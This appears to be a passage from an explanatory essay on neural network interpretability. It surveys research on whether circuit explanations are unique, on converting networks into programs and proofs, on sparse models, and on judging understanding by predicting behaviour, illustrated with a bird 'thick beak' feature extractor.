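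They first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole job alone, and found 85. They then interpreted each neuron in these parts as a logic gate. Each part had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms passed the swap test perfectly, with a total of 159 ways of matching them to the network.

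Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations. This is mildly encouraging for extractors, which compute many concepts at once, but logic gates are much simpler than photographs.

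These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues grant that the problem might disappear at larger scales, but they ask anyone who believes this to show why. They also tested a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. In its last few layers alone, they found 3,209 parts that could each do what those layers do as a whole.

Another reply is that the explanations may differ less than they seem to. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits that continue a repeated sequence, using five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits differed according to how common the words were, but those found with rare words also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers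 also built small models that used two different mechanisms, and could distinguish the two with their tests.

Other results are less reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can also change it substantially, and proposes stability guarantees. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in three families of language models and found that alternative explanations were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence.

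Alternative accounts of the extractor's computation matter more when they differ on something a user cares about. Two accounts of a beak detector may divide the same calculation differently and still give the same score for every bird. But if the score depends only on the beak in one account and also on the plumage in the other, the accounts conflict, and changing the plumage in a picture can show which is right about the plumage.

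### Programs, proofs and sparser networks

A researcher can avoid some of these disputes by turning the network into something that other people can run, prove or read in full.

In 2024, Michaud and colleagues presented MIPS, a method that converts a trained network into a Python program. It works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state forward. Suppose such a network has learned to add two binary numbers digit by digit. Its state is a list of decimal numbers, but the states it reaches may fall into just two clusters, one for "carry 0" and one for "carry 1". MIPS tries to rewrite the state as whole numbers or bits, tabulates how they change with each input, and searches for a short formula that reproduces the table. In this example, the new carry is 1 if at least two of three values (the two digits and the old carry) are 1.

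MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, asked to write programs for the same tasks, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. Such a program can replace the network, leaving nothing opaque. But the method depends on the network's internal state having a simple discrete form. It failed on almost half of these small tasks, and there is little reason to expect such a form in a network that processes photographs of birds.

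In 2024, Gross and colleagues asked whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove things about it. They trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers. The simplest way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. With 64 possible numbers in four positions, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. Someone who knows that the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it can check those two steps separately, using far fewer cases. There are, for example, 64², or 4,096, pairs of numbers to compare.

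The shorter proof usually guarantees a lower accuracy than the model has, because it must allow for the worst possible error at each step. Across 102 proof strategies and 151 trained models, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding, and that a more faithful account of the model gave tighter guarantees. Proof length and the tightness of the guarantee can therefore measure understanding without relying on anyone's feeling of insight. They also expose what the account leaves out. Small, patternless errors accumulated from step to step and weakened the guarantees, which the researchers regard as a central challenge for the method.

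A proof about "thick beak" is also harder than one about "the largest of four numbers", because nobody can write down exactly which arrays of pixels show a thick beak. A proof could still establish something narrower, such as a limit on how much the thick-beak score can change when only the background changes.

Another approach is to train networks whose computation is easier to trace. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed everything that a simple task didn't need. One task was to close a quotation in computer code with the right kind of mark. A person can follow every connection in the remaining circuit, which detects that a quotation has opened, records whether the mark was single or double, and copies that information to the end.

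For a given size, sparser models were easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They worked with text and chose tasks with simple rules. Their results show that training can make some computations readable, but not whether a sparse image network could recognise a beak accurately and still be readable.

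The most direct answer to the critic of two-stage models is to do without a neural extractor. LeaPR (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) uses a language model to write features as short programs. Each program takes an input, such as a chess position or an image, and returns a number. A decision tree then uses these numbers to make predictions. In one version, the language model writes new features for individual branches as needed. On chess, images and text, the results were often competitive with those of neural networks.

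Every step of such a model can be inspected, but a function's name may not describe what it computes. A function called "beak thickness" might count dark pixels near the edge of the bird. A programmer could discover this by reading the code, which is an advantage over a neural extractor, though a long list of intricate functions could be exhausting to read. The approach also works only for concepts that short code can compute. Counting the pieces on a chessboard is easy to program, but developers turned to neural networks for finding a beak in a photograph because hand-written rules worked poorly.

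### Is it enough to predict what the model will do?

Some philosophers and researchers would call all this effort misdirected, because they think a person can understand a system without reading its parts if she can answer questions about what it would do under other conditions. Geiger and colleagues draw on a related account, in which explaining an event means identifying what made a difference to it and saying what would have happened otherwise. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position, in which an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model. Someone who holds this position can accept 45,543 explanations of one XOR network, as long as they all give the right answers.

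This view is testable. A birder who claims to understand the "thick beak" score should be able to predict how it will change if the plumage turns brown, a branch hides the beak or the bird turns its head. A diagram of the circuit is of little use to her if she can't make these predictions.

It is hard to decide which questions to ask. Every question about the 200 familiar species has the same answer for the depth-and-length extractor and the lookup extractor. A person who has learned only from their behaviour may predict both perfectly on those species, then be wrong about one extractor when a new species appears. The hidden branch that responds to one artificial texture is even harder to test for, because nobody would think to ask about that texture.

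Reading the parts can suggest those questions. Olah and colleagues hold claims about circuits to a similar standard, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. A fair test would give one group of people a circuit and another group only examples of the model's behaviour, then ask both to predict scores for unfamiliar birds. If the first group did no better, the circuit would have added little practical understanding.

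### What each result would justify saying about a beak score

"We understand the extractor" can mean any of these achievements, and they justify different claims. The table applies them to an extractor that outputs a "thick beak" score.

| Evidence | Claim it would justify | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| The score follows changes to the beak and ignores changes to the plumage | The score responds to beaks in pictures like the ones tested | How the extractor computes it, and what happens elsewhere |
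| Hand-set weights reproduce the score closely | A known method is enough to produce most of the behaviour | Small weights, rare causes and sensitivity to faint changes |
| Swaps succeed with a simple mapping on new species, and fail on an untrained network | Internal values play the roles that the proposed algorithm gives them | Whether another algorithm passes too |
| A program replaces the extractor | People can read the computation that produces the score | Whether the score deserves its name |
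| A proof limits the effect of the background | The limit holds for every image the proof covers, including manipulated ones | Anything the proof doesn't state, including whether the beak is thick |
| A sparse circuit computes the score by itself | The listed connections are enough for this task in this model | How denser models do the same task |
| People correctly predict scores for unfamiliar birds | They can anticipate the extractor in cases of that kind | Cases that nobody thought to include |
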